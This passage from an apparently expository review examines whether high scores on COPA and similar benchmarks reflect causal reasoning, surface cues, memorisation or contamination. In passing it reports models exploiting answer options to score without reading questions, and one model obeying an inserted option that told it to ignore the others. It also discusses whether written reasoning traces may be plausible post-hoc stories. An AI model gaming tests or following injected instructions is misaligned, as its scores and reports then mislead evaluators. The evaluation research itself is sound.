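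The last column comes from a correction that Holtzman and colleagues propose. A language model gives probabilities to strings of words, and a string can be improbable just because it is an unusual way to put something. For the premise "The bar closed because", GPT-3 preferred "it was crowded" to "it was 3 AM". The correction divides out how probable each alternative is without the premise:

score(y) = P(y | premise) / P(y | "because")

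This is the PMI of the early COPA systems, calculated with whole sentences. It removes the preference that let the models score 56% when they saw only the alternatives, yet it raised accuracy for seven of the eight model sizes. For those seven, the preference therefore caused more errors than it prevented once the models had the premise.

Holtzman and colleagues also reversed each question, so that the model judged how probable "the bar closed" was after "it was crowded so" and after "it was 3 AM so". The scored text is then the same for both alternatives, so an answer-only score is exactly 50%. The largest GPT-3 still got 83.6%. This is good evidence that a preference for certain alternatives contributed little to its COPA score, although word association between premise and alternative could still have helped.

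### Three explanations tested in 2024

Later models do much better on other benchmarks when given only the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). Unlike COPA, these benchmarks have four options per question, and ARC and MMLU mostly test factual knowledge.

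Given only the answer options, the models beat the majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct, in 11 of 12 cases. LLaMA-2 had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. The prompts also included 5 to 25 solved examples, which are too few to teach a model the dataset's word statistics but might be enough to suggest a simple pattern.

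Balepur and colleagues first checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They showed the models each question but left the options blank, left them out, or replaced all four with the correct answer. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could then do well, and none clearly did. This check can't detect every kind of memorisation. A model might have been trained on a web page that gave the right answer but listed the options in another order, or didn't list them at all. It would fail the check but could still pick out the memorised answer when shown the real options.

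The next explanation was that models compare the options with each other. To test it, Balepur and colleagues showed one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They converted the verdicts into a score for each question:

- If the model accepted no option, it got 0.25, as for a guess.
- If it accepted some options but not the correct one, it got 0.
- If it accepted k options including the correct one, it got 1/k.

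On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that comparison helps. But yes-or-no verdicts also leave out how likely the model thinks each option is. A model that considers the right option 90% likely to be correct and each of the other three 60% likely will accept all four and score 0.25, even though it would have chosen correctly from the full list with the same estimates. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this analysis did better when they judged the endings separately.

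One possible explanation is that a model infers the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as the answer-only prompt. In 11 of 12 cases it also worked better than giving the model an unrelated question, so the invented questions carried useful information.

They then read 50 of LLaMA-2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the original. None had the same wording, which is some evidence against memorisation.

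### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can write out a chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (ACL conference, July 2026), Balepur, Rudinger and Atrey Desai used these traces to study how models answer correctly when they see only the answer choices. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The prompts had no solved examples and told the models to use "any strategy necessary".

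Each model took each benchmark with and without reasoning, which gives 36 comparisons. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of them when the models saw the question (the paper's introduction gives 27), and in 15 when they saw only the options. All the models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. It would get that score if it could answer about 41% of the questions from the options alone and guessed at random on the rest.

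The appendix gives exact answer-only scores for six of the models:

| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
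| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

The models achieved most of their answer-only accuracy without any written reasoning. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its answer-only accuracy rose only slightly. They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option, in case the models were guessing only because they had to, and accuracy usually fell by only a few points.

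When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA without reasoning, they scored about as well with the question removed as with it included. Much of their ordinary score may therefore come from the answer options. When the models reasoned, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably.

### What the traces contain

One author then read 180 answer-only traces from ARC, split equally among Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3, and sorted their strategies into five kinds. A second author independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed 93% of the time.

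| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "Need energy to survive" stands out as a universal truth |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to make results reliable |
| Shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

A trace could use several of these strategies. The paper describes only the shallow cues as clearly problematic, because the other strategies use the skills that the questions were meant to test, or harder ones. In a regression on the ARC traces, shallow cues were associated with wrong answers (p = 0.002). The paper's text reports the same association for traces that didn't support their own answer, but its table gives p = 0.067. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

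When a trace included a guess at the question and the answer was right, the guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, the rates were 9% and 13%. This difference could mean that the models succeed by recovering the question, but it could also arise if a model selects an option for some other reason and then generates a question to fit it. If that option is correct, the generated question will often match the original.

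In one published trace, Gemini was given only the options: oil, coal, trees and aluminum. It looked for the odd one out and considered both trees (the only renewable resource) and aluminum (the only metal). It chose trees because "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" seemed the more likely exam question. It's hard to tell whether this is a shallow trick or a good inference.

Another question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The paper classes this as a shallow cue. Gemini found the trees answer in much the same way, but that question was about being renewable, whereas being outside the kitchen has nothing to do with exothermic reactions.

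When the car engine was replaced with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer to the question, Gemini now wrongly picked the glass bottle as the outlier. The fix follows an old rule for exam writers that all the options should be of the same kind.

### How far to trust written reasoning

All of this depends on whether a trace describes how the model reached its answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger made three checks, and the traces passed them all:

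1. Models kept the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than chance would predict.
2. GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen, with over 90% accuracy.
3. The authors altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or by replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

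These checks would catch a trace unrelated to the answer, but not a plausible story made up to justify it. Such a story would also support the chosen option, so it would pass the second check. It could pass the first too, if the same hidden preference determined the answer both times. The third check used changes that were very hard to miss, whereas the concern with surface cues is slight imbalances in wording, which a model may respond to without ever mentioning them, much as Pfungst's questioners made head movements they couldn't have reported.

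The paper cautiously calls the traces "soft evidence". They are probably most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test by experiment. Gemini's trace suggested that it was looking for an outlier, and when a different option was made the outlier, its answer changed accordingly. This test is much better evidence than the trace alone, but the paper reports it for only one question. Doing the same for all 180 traces would show how often the models used the strategies they described.

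### Whether answer-only success is a flaw

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, argue that a person who picked the right option without reading the question would not have understood it, and that the same goes for a model. They try to measure how much of an ordinary answer comes from the options. They take the model's two highest-scoring options and compare their log-probabilities with and without the question, as in this invented case:

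| | With question | Without question | Change due to question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | −4 | −5 | +1 |
| Runner-up | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Lead of chosen option | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the chosen option leads by 3 and already led by 2 before the model saw the question, the question added only 1, so Cho and colleagues count the decision as driven by the options. By this measure, 20% to 40% of decisions were option-driven when the prompt listed the options, and 50% to 60% when the model scored each option separately as a continuation of the text.

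The measure can't show that the model ignored the question. In the example, the question favoured the chosen option too, and a different question might have changed the model's choice. Removing the question also gives the model an unusual input, the problem Elazar and colleagues raised about similar tests.

Cho and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with an irrelevant one. When they scored each option by its raw probability, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose "Hello, everyone." on 93% of HellaSwag questions. This reflects the scoring more than the model, because a short, common phrase is nearly always more probable than a long, specific one. It is more worrying that on 27% of MMLU questions, with the options listed in the prompt, the model chose an option that instructed it to ignore the others. To fix this, they score each option by how much the question raises its probability,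 which is close to the correction that Holtzman and colleagues had used on COPA.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the options and correct answers alone.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
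| TruthfulQA, new version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

GoldenSwag's makers deleted questions that models could answer from the endings alone, but a model trained on the endings alone did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. Their filter used prompted models, which evidently miss many of the cues that a trained model can find. On MMLU-Pro, the same Qwen model scored only 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training. Answer-only scores from prompted and trained models therefore measure different things.

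Chandak and colleagues think multiple choice itself is the problem, because telling a right answer from wrong ones is easier than coming up with the right answer. They propose having the model answer without options and using a second model to check whether its answer matches the correct one. On hard mathematics problems, this method's grades agreed almost perfectly with an exact automatic check (0.97, where 1 is perfect), while multiple-choice results agreed poorly (0.26). *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) supports their view with results from 27 models and 15 benchmarks. It found that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options, and that harder wrong options don't reliably prevent this.

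Srikanth and Rudinger, however, call answer-only scores "agnostic warning signs". They imagine a person learning a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. The person has to cheat if we hide the context, but may still learn to do the task properly when they can see everything. Chandak and colleagues accept that models need not use these shortcuts when they can see the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger go further and argue that answering correctly without the question may itself take skill.

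Much of this disagreement goes away if we judge the model and the test separately. Srikanth and Rudinger are right about the model. If it infers a missing science question and answers it, it has shown some knowledge of science, perhaps more than the test required. But answer-only success is still a defect in a test whose scores are supposed to show that a model can use the question, because the model can earn points without reading the question.

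Solved examples in the prompt may make models rely even less on the question. Elazar and colleagues found that GPT-3 relied less on part of its input as they gave it more examples, even though its accuracy improved. Cho and colleagues found that when the prompt listed the options, more examples made Llama's choices depend more on them. Both results are consistent with those of Kavumba and colleagues, who found that the gap between RoBERTa's Easy and Hard scores grew as they trained it on more COPA questions.

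### What carries over to COPA

The skilful strategies in the traces would be less useful on COPA. With two alternatives, neither can be the odd one out. Eliminating false statements doesn't help either, because "He got a hole in his sock" is not false in the way "spiders eat grass" is. A model could try to guess the premise, but Balanced COPA shows that a writer can nearly always find a premise for either alternative. The model would have to judge which event a question writer was more likely to start from. Causal knowledge might help, because a hammer dropped on a foot has more obvious consequences than a hole in a sock, but the model would be using that knowledge to predict the writer's choice rather than to explain the broken toe.

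Questions with only two options can still contain other cues, as the 83% accuracy on the new TruthfulQA shows. COPA also couldn't easily switch to free answers, because Chandak and colleagues' method needs questions specific enough to have one correct answer, and a COPA question such as why a man broke his toe has many.

Testing a current model on COPA's alternatives alone would take little compute. A score near GPT-3's 56% would suggest that better models get little more information from the alternatives. A much higher score would be harder to interpret because COPA's questions and answers have been public since 2011. The model might be making inferences about the writers, or it might have memorized the answers.

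## Tests with reworded and newly written questions

If researchers reword a test's questions or write new ones, a model that relies on surface cues or memorised answers should lose accuracy, because its success depends on the original questions, while a model that has learned the task should not. Since 2024, several groups have tried this on COPA and similar benchmarks, and most report that scores fell. The reason for the drop is hard to determine, because new questions can also be more difficult than the old ones or of lower quality.

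### COPA scores since 2020

COPA leaves little room to measure further improvement. In 2024, Roemmele and Gordon tested 11 open models on its 500 test questions, with four solved examples in each prompt. Llama 2 70B scored 97.6%, and they wrote that COPA "will soon become outdated". Larger models did not always score higher. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 90.2%, while BLOOM, with 176 billion, scored 57.6%.

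*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher score, 99.1%, for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. The paper's figures suggest that the model was tested on all 1,000 questions, so it got about nine wrong. Its score matches the 99% human accuracy that COPA's organisers reported in 2012. Nobody seems to have published COPA scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, but such scores would tell us little, because even a perfect model would answer only about nine more questions correctly than Claude 3 Opus did.

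Small differences between published scores mean very little. Llama 2 7B scored 82.6% in Roemmele and Gordon's test. The chat version scored 75.2% in Chi and colleagues' test, where the prompt included no solved examples, and 81.2% when they prompted it to reason before answering.

Recent results on XCOPA, a version of COPA in 11 other languages, are even harder to interpret. *SoT* (2025) reports that a small DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 15.0% when asked directly and 59.2% with the best prompt tested. Guessing would give 50%, so the 15.0% score probably means the model often failed to answer in the required form. These scores don't measure how well the best current models do in other languages.

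### Contamination

COPA has been on the web since 2011, so the web text used to train language models may include its questions. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large collections of training text for questions from 82 test sets. It counted a question as present if one document contained all of its parts. By this measure, RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, contains every COPA test question. The other three contain only about 1% of them. RedPajama most likely picked up a copy of the whole file. The search did not cover the answer key, so we can't tell whether the copy included the correct answers.

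A model may have seen a question without benefiting from it. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimate the benefit by removing the contaminated questions and checking how much the score changes:

estimated gain = accuracy on all questions − accuracy on uncontaminated questions

OpenAI had made a similar comparison for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI flagged 45% of the Winograd questions as possibly contaminated, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the rest.

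Singh and colleagues applied their formula to 13 benchmarks and seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They concluded that developers had often underestimated the effect of contamination, but they found no significant gain for COPA. This is only mildly reassuring, because they searched for shared strings of at least eight tokens. COPA's sentences average about six words, so the method could miss a premise copied word for word. And if a model has seen the whole test set, no uncontaminated questions are left for the comparison.

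Researchers who can't see a model's training data have to infer contamination from its behaviour. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 write three altered versions of each XCOPA question and then pick the original from the four. Both models picked the original often enough for the paper to call XCOPA highly contaminated. But a model might also pick the original because it reads better than the altered versions.

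*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) used a better test, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset in its published order than in a shuffled one. A model that was not trained on the file should not consistently favor the published order. Nearly all of the seven models showed signs of contamination on nearly all of the seven benchmarks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects results from several such studies, which found signs of XCOPA contamination in nine of ten models.

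A recent model has therefore probably seen COPA. The best way to find out how much this helps is to give the model questions it can't have seen.

### Reasons for a lower score

A model may do worse on a changed test because it can no longer rely on surface cues or memorised answers. The new questions may also be harder or contain mistakes, or the researchers may have scored them differently. Giving both versions to people shows whether the new questions are harder or faulty. Starting from questions that the model can't have seen rules out memorisation. Answer-only tests on both versions would show whether the changes removed cues, but none of the studies below seems to have run them.

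### The same questions in new words

WinoGrande is a useful first case because few of its questions have leaked. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found 1.1% of them online, compared with 29.1% for MMLU. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions for *WinoWhat*. They had five language models rewrite each sentence so that the blank came at the end, chose the best version of each by hand and corrected 433 of those versions. They left out about 100 questions that they considered faulty or doubtful.

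| Model | WinoGrande | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

All ten models in the main comparison lost 6 to 12 points. Gevers and colleagues suspected memorisation and checked for it in models whose training data they could search. They found none of the questions in Pythia's training data, yet the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. In RedPajama, which they treated as LLaMA 1's training data, they found 22 questions, mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples.

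LLaMA 1 did not do significantly better on those 22 questions, but a test with so few could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the 22 questions are only 1.7% of the set, so memorising them could account for at most 1.7 of the 10 points that the largest LLaMA 1 model lost.

This rules out memorised copies as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the models had relied on surface cues in WinoGrande, because Gevers and colleagues changed the scoring along with the wording. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because _ is too large", for example, the original method puts each candidate in the blank and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow, "is too large". With the blank at the end, no words follow, so the new method compares the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase" themselves.

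The new method can therefore favor common phrases, a bias that Holtzman and colleagues corrected for on COPA. The original method largely avoids this bias because it scores the same words in both cases, so the change in scoring could account for part of the drop. Gevers and colleagues argue that their method measures the task better, but they admit that they can't separate the effect of the new method from the effect of the paraphrasing. They plan to test paraphrases that leave the blank in the middle.

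They also do not report human accuracy on the paraphrases. Three of them checked a sample of 100, but only for grammar and the position of the blank. They acknowledge that some sentences sound unnatural.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. It compared ten models' accuracy on original and paraphrased versions of 100 questions from the old Winograd Schema Challenge, many of which are in training data, and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public. Accuracy fell by an average of 24 points on the Winograd questions and 9 points on the WinoGrande ones. The change of scoring applies to both samples, so something else must have made the old Winograd questions easier in their original wording. Memorisation is a plausible reason, but Elazar and colleagues found that those questions also contain more surface cues.

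*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a cleaner test of rewording. It contains seven variants of each of 1,600 questions, half of them in English and half in Chinese. One variant restates the context and the right ending in other words, so that "A lady walks to a barbell" becomes "A woman approaches a weightlifting bar". This rewording caused the models very little difficulty.

If the models had succeeded by recalling the exact text, restating it should have lowered their scores. Literal memorisation therefore seems to matter little for HellaSwag. The result is less useful for judging surface cues, because Li and colleagues kept the original wrong endings. In English, these machine-written endings let later models score well without seeing the context.

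### The same situations with different questions

The other six variants in HellaSwag-Pro change what the model has to do:

| Variant | Task |
|---|---|
| Reverse conversion | Choose the context that best fits a given ending |
| Causal inference | Choose the reason for the action |
| Sentence ordering | Put the shuffled sentences in order |
| Scenario refinement | Choose an ending after the context has changed |
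| Negation | Choose what the person will not do |
| Critical testing | Recognise that none of the endings fits |

Li and colleagues had the language model Qwen-Max draft the variants, then checked them by hand and kept fewer than half. They tested 41 models and a group of people.

| | Chinese originals | Chinese variants | English originals | English variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
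| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.6% | 78.4% | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.8% | 48.6% | 72.5% | 41.3% |

GPT-4o's average score over the two languages fell from 90.0% on the original questions to 76.1% on the variants. Unlike WinoWhat, this test also included people as a control. They did slightly better on the variants than on the originals, so the variants can't be much harder for people or have many mislabeled answers.

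The Chinese questions provide another control, because Li and colleagues created them for this study and the models can't have memorised them. GPT-4o still lost 9 points on the Chinese variants, and twice as much on the English ones. It may have lost more in English because it had memorised the English originals, which have been public since 2019. But the Chinese variants may also have been easier because Qwen-Max wrote both them and their originals, which could have made the two more alike.

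Li and colleagues conclude that models don't truly understand the commonsense knowledge behind the questions. Their most dramatic result, an average of 9.0% on the negation variant, is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model that merely failed to understand the question should score about 25%, the score expected from guessing, so something must have steered the models towards wrong answers.

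The example printed in the paper suggests that grammar affected the models' choices. The context ends with "The lady will not", and the correct ending begins with "swings", which is ungrammatical there. Two of the wrong endings begin with "bend" and "adjust", which fit. Li and colleagues scored the open models by the probability they assigned to each ending, which would tend to favor the grammatical ones, whereas people can disregard the grammatical error.

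The correct answer is also an odd thing to say, because people rarely deny something that nobody would expect. If many of the negation questions are like this one, they contain a new surface cue that points to the wrong answer.

Prompting also made a large difference. When the open models saw three solved examples and reasoned in English before answering, their average accuracy on the variants rose from 44.8% to 65.5%. They therefore had much of the ability that their lower scores suggested they lacked.

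Li and colleagues also count how often a model solves both an original question and its variant. Llama 3 70B solved 72.5% of the English originals and 41.3% of the variants. If the two results were unrelated, it would solve both in 29.9% of cases (0.725 × 0.413), and it actually did so in 30.6%. On average, then, knowing that the model had solved the original was almost no help in predicting whether it would solve the variant. This might mean that its knowledge is very shallow, or that the variants mostly test other skills, such as handling negation or putting sentences in order. Li and colleagues say they did not investigate why the scores fell.

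CausalFlip also contains different questions about the same events. It pairs questions that have opposite answers, then puts one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test data. Wang and colleagues used one small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and three kinds of causal structure, with 1,000 test questions for each.

| Structure | Not trained on the task | Trained on answers only | Trained on reasoning and answers |
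|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Chain of causes | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Common effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the middle column to matching by meaning. But a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would get nearly every test question wrong. If the trained model had matched questions this way, it should have scored well below the untrained model, but the scores were nearly the same. The model apparently learned very little from the answers alone and was little affected by the misleading similarity between training and test questions.

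Training on reasoning worked much better, perhaps because the reasoning describes the causal structure, which gives the model far more information than a "yes" or "no". CausalFlip has no older test to compare with, so it can't show the kind of drop that the other studies do.

### Questions about later events

Another way to prevent memorisation is to write questions about events that happened after a model's training data ends. Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe 2024 from articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January and April 2024. All four of the models they tested had training data that ended in August 2023 or earlier. They had GPT-3.5 write questions about causes and effects from the articles, in an easy and a hard version. The hard version includes invented cause-and-effect pairs as wrong answers. They compared CausalProbe 2024 with COPA and two other causal benchmarks.

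| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (2011) | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE (2022) | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet (2024) | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Claude scored 30 points lower on the hard version than on COPA. Chi and colleagues conclude that scores fell mainly because the text was new, and that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training data instead of reasoning.

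The table only weakly supports the paper's claim that accuracy falls steadily as the benchmarks get newer. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, which is two years older. The benchmarks also differ in much more than age. COPA's questions use very short sentences about things like spilled drinks and broken toes, while CausalProbe's questions are about news stories and come with a background passage.

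People found the new questions harder too. Chi and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, and gave each of them 20 questions from the hard version. They averaged 87%, about 12 points below human accuracy on COPA. In a further check, at least two of three volunteers chose the official answer on 232 of 260 questions. The other 28 may be ambiguous or wrong. Claude's score rose from 69.2% to 73.3% when only the 232 were counted, so faulty questions account for only a few points of its drop, and greater difficulty may account for many more.

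Chi and colleagues also try to confirm that the text was new to the models, using a statistic called Min-K% Prob. It measures how probable a model finds the least probable words in a text, on the assumption that unfamiliar text contains a few very improbable words. For the least probable 20% of tokens, Llama 3 had an average negative log-probability of 12.2 on COPA and 7.8 on the hard version of CausalProbe. A larger value means less probable words, so under that assumption COPA looks like the less familiar text, which is the opposite of how Chi and colleagues seem to have interpreted the result.

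Neither reading would prove much, because the words in a long news passage are easier to predict than those in an isolated sentence. The publication dates are much better evidence that the models had not seen the articles.

Memorised questions can't explain the models' scores on CausalProbe, but those scores can't show that memory explains the higher scores on the older tests. To test that, Chi and colleagues would need a second set of questions, written by GPT-3.5 in the same way but from articles that the models had probably seen. If the models scored much higher on that set, the likely reason would be that they had seen the articles before.

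### COPA questions written by language models

The most direct evidence about memorisation on COPA comes from Roemmele and Gordon, two of its authors. They had the same 11 models write new COPA questions, about 1,000 each, using prompts that included three questions from the development set. An expert and two outside raters then answered 300 questions from each model. A question counted as valid only if all three chose the alternative the model had written as the correct one.

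| Model | Accuracy on COPA | Valid questions written | Accuracy on new valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B | 53.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 53.8% | 11.3% | 56.1% |
| BLOOM 176B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 62.8% |
| MPT 7B | 65.6% | 22.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.6% | 19.7% | 87.1% |
| Falcon 40B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 88.2% |
| MPT 30B | 84.8% | 30.0% | 88.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.0% | 33.0% | 91.3% |
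| Phi-2 | 90.2% | 44.0% | 94.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.8% | 31.0% | 94.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.6% | 46.3% | 98.6% |

The last column combines the valid questions from all the models. Ten of the 11 models did better on these new questions than on COPA, although they can't have memorised the answers. Roemmele and Gordon take this as evidence that high COPA scores don't come only from memorisation. They also checked the models' output for copies of existing COPA questions and found only copies of examples shown in the prompt.

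This is fairly strong evidence, but the new questions were probably easier than the originals, which could hide a small benefit from memorisation. The experiment also doesn't help in judging surface cues, because the models imitated COPA's questions and may have imitated their cues too.

The failed questions show how hard COPA questions are to write. In one, the premise is "I ate the moldy bread" and the two possible results are vomiting and a stomachache, which are about equally plausible. Even among the valid questions Llama 2 70B wrote, one of COPA's original authors would have accepted only 62% for the benchmark, or about 29% of all the questions it wrote.

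Models that answered COPA well also tended to write more valid questions, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). A model writing a question has no answer options to compare and no cues from a human author to exploit. It has to produce all three events itself, including a suitable wrong alternative. If high COPA scores came only from cues in the alternatives, there would be little reason for them to correlate with success at writing questions.

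The correlation is still limited evidence, because it rests on 11 models and better models tend to be better at most things, including following the format of an example. A model also seems able to imitate a good question without being able to answer it. Falcon 7B wrote 34 questions that the raters accepted, but it got exactly half of them right when Roemmele and Gordon gave them back to it.

Llama 2 70B scored 97.6% at answering these questions but 46.3% at writing them. This gap is weak evidence that the model lacks causal knowledge, because writing the questions takes skill and nobody measured how many valid ones an untrained person would write from three examples.

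### Results for newer models

The studies that found a drop tested models from 2024 and earlier. On HellaSwag-Pro, even the strongest of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with the leading models of 2026.

*BrainBench* (2026) is a new commonsense test rather than a changed version of an old one, but it gives models the same questions in English and Chinese. Translation changes the words and keeps the problem, so cues that depend on English wording should stop working. Average accuracy fell only from 66.6% in English to 64.0% in Chinese. The change varied a good deal between models. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking lost 8.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 6.0 to reach 83.3%. Since the benchmark is new, memorised answers probably had little effect in either language.

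These results suggest that recent models' correct answers to such questions don't depend on English wording, although the models still get many of them wrong. GPT-4o scored 39.7% on BrainBench and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Because the two generations differ so much, GPT-4o's 14-point loss on HellaSwag-Pro is a poor guide to how much a current model would lose.

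## What a benchmark score can show about causal reasoning

COPA scores have risen from about 60% in 2012 to 99.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Anyone who takes this as progress in causal reasoning relies on an argument like the following:

1. The model scored high on COPA.
2. A system can score high on COPA only by reasoning about causes and effects.
3. So the model reasons about causes and effects.

Surface cues are a reason to doubt that a high score requires causal reasoning. RoBERTa scored 59.6% when it saw only the alternatives, without the event whose cause or effect it was meant to choose. But this shows only that a model can score about 60% without causal reasoning. No published answer-only model comes close to the 97.6% that Llama 2 70B scored on COPA, so cues in the alternatives are a poor reason to dismiss a score that high. Memorised questions and word association are more serious objections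 at that level.

A high score on a dataset with surface cues can't show that a model used them. Critics who argue that a model cannot reason because the alternatives contain cues therefore need evidence that the model uses those cues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Clever Hans with an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The classifier's accuracy didn't reveal how it worked. Pfungst had to change what Hans could see to find out how the horse was answering, and the nearest equivalent for COPA is retraining on balanced questions.

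Proof that a model uses surface cues would not show that it can't reason, because it may use cues on some questions and reason on others. BERT almost certainly used some cues, but it still scored 74.5% after training on data where those cues didn't help predict the answer.

### How much of a score cues could supply

A rough estimate, worked out here and not taken from any of the papers, shows how much cues could matter. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and on the rest does only as well as RoBERTa did without the premise. Then:

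score = k + (1 − k) × 0.596

k = (score − 0.596) / 0.404

If the model instead guesses fairly on the rest, 0.5 replaces both 0.596 and 0.404 in the formula for k.

| Model | Score | k with fair guessing | k with cues | Points supplied by cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 76.5% | 53% | 42% | 5.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.7% | 75% | 70% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.6% | 95% | 94% | 0.6 |

Cues matter less at the top because a model that knows nearly all the answers has few questions left to use them on.

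The estimate assumes that cues are equally common in the questions a model can answer without them and in the rest, and that they never lead it to a wrong answer on the former. It also treats 59.6% as the highest score possible from the alternatives alone, though it is only a lower bound on that score. If a better model could get 70% from them, k would be 59% for RoBERTa and 92% for Llama. For Llama, 70% may be too high, since its prompt included only four solved examples, which gave it little chance to learn the habits of COPA's writers.

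In the least favourable case, the cues all fall on questions the model doesn't know. Under the earlier simplification, cues in the alternatives determine the answer to about 19% of the questions, so k would fall to 34% for BERT, 56% for RoBERTa and 76% for Llama. This case seems unlikely, because the questions with cues were, if anything, slightly easier for systems that had never trained on COPA.

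BERT and RoBERTa scored 74.3% and 86.1% after training on half of Balanced COPA, which has about as many questions as the original set. Assuming fair guessing, those scores give a k of 49% and 72%, and both fall between the two estimates in the table. This supports the estimates, but only loosely, because scores varied by about two points between runs and a one-point change in score changes k by two points.

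None of this shows that the model reaches its answers by causal reasoning. Answers that come from memorisation or word association also count towards k. The 2017 word-pair system, a program that counted which words appear in causes and effects, scored 71.4%. That gives a k of 43% if its guesses were fair, and BERT's k in 2019 may have been no higher.

### Association and causal knowledge

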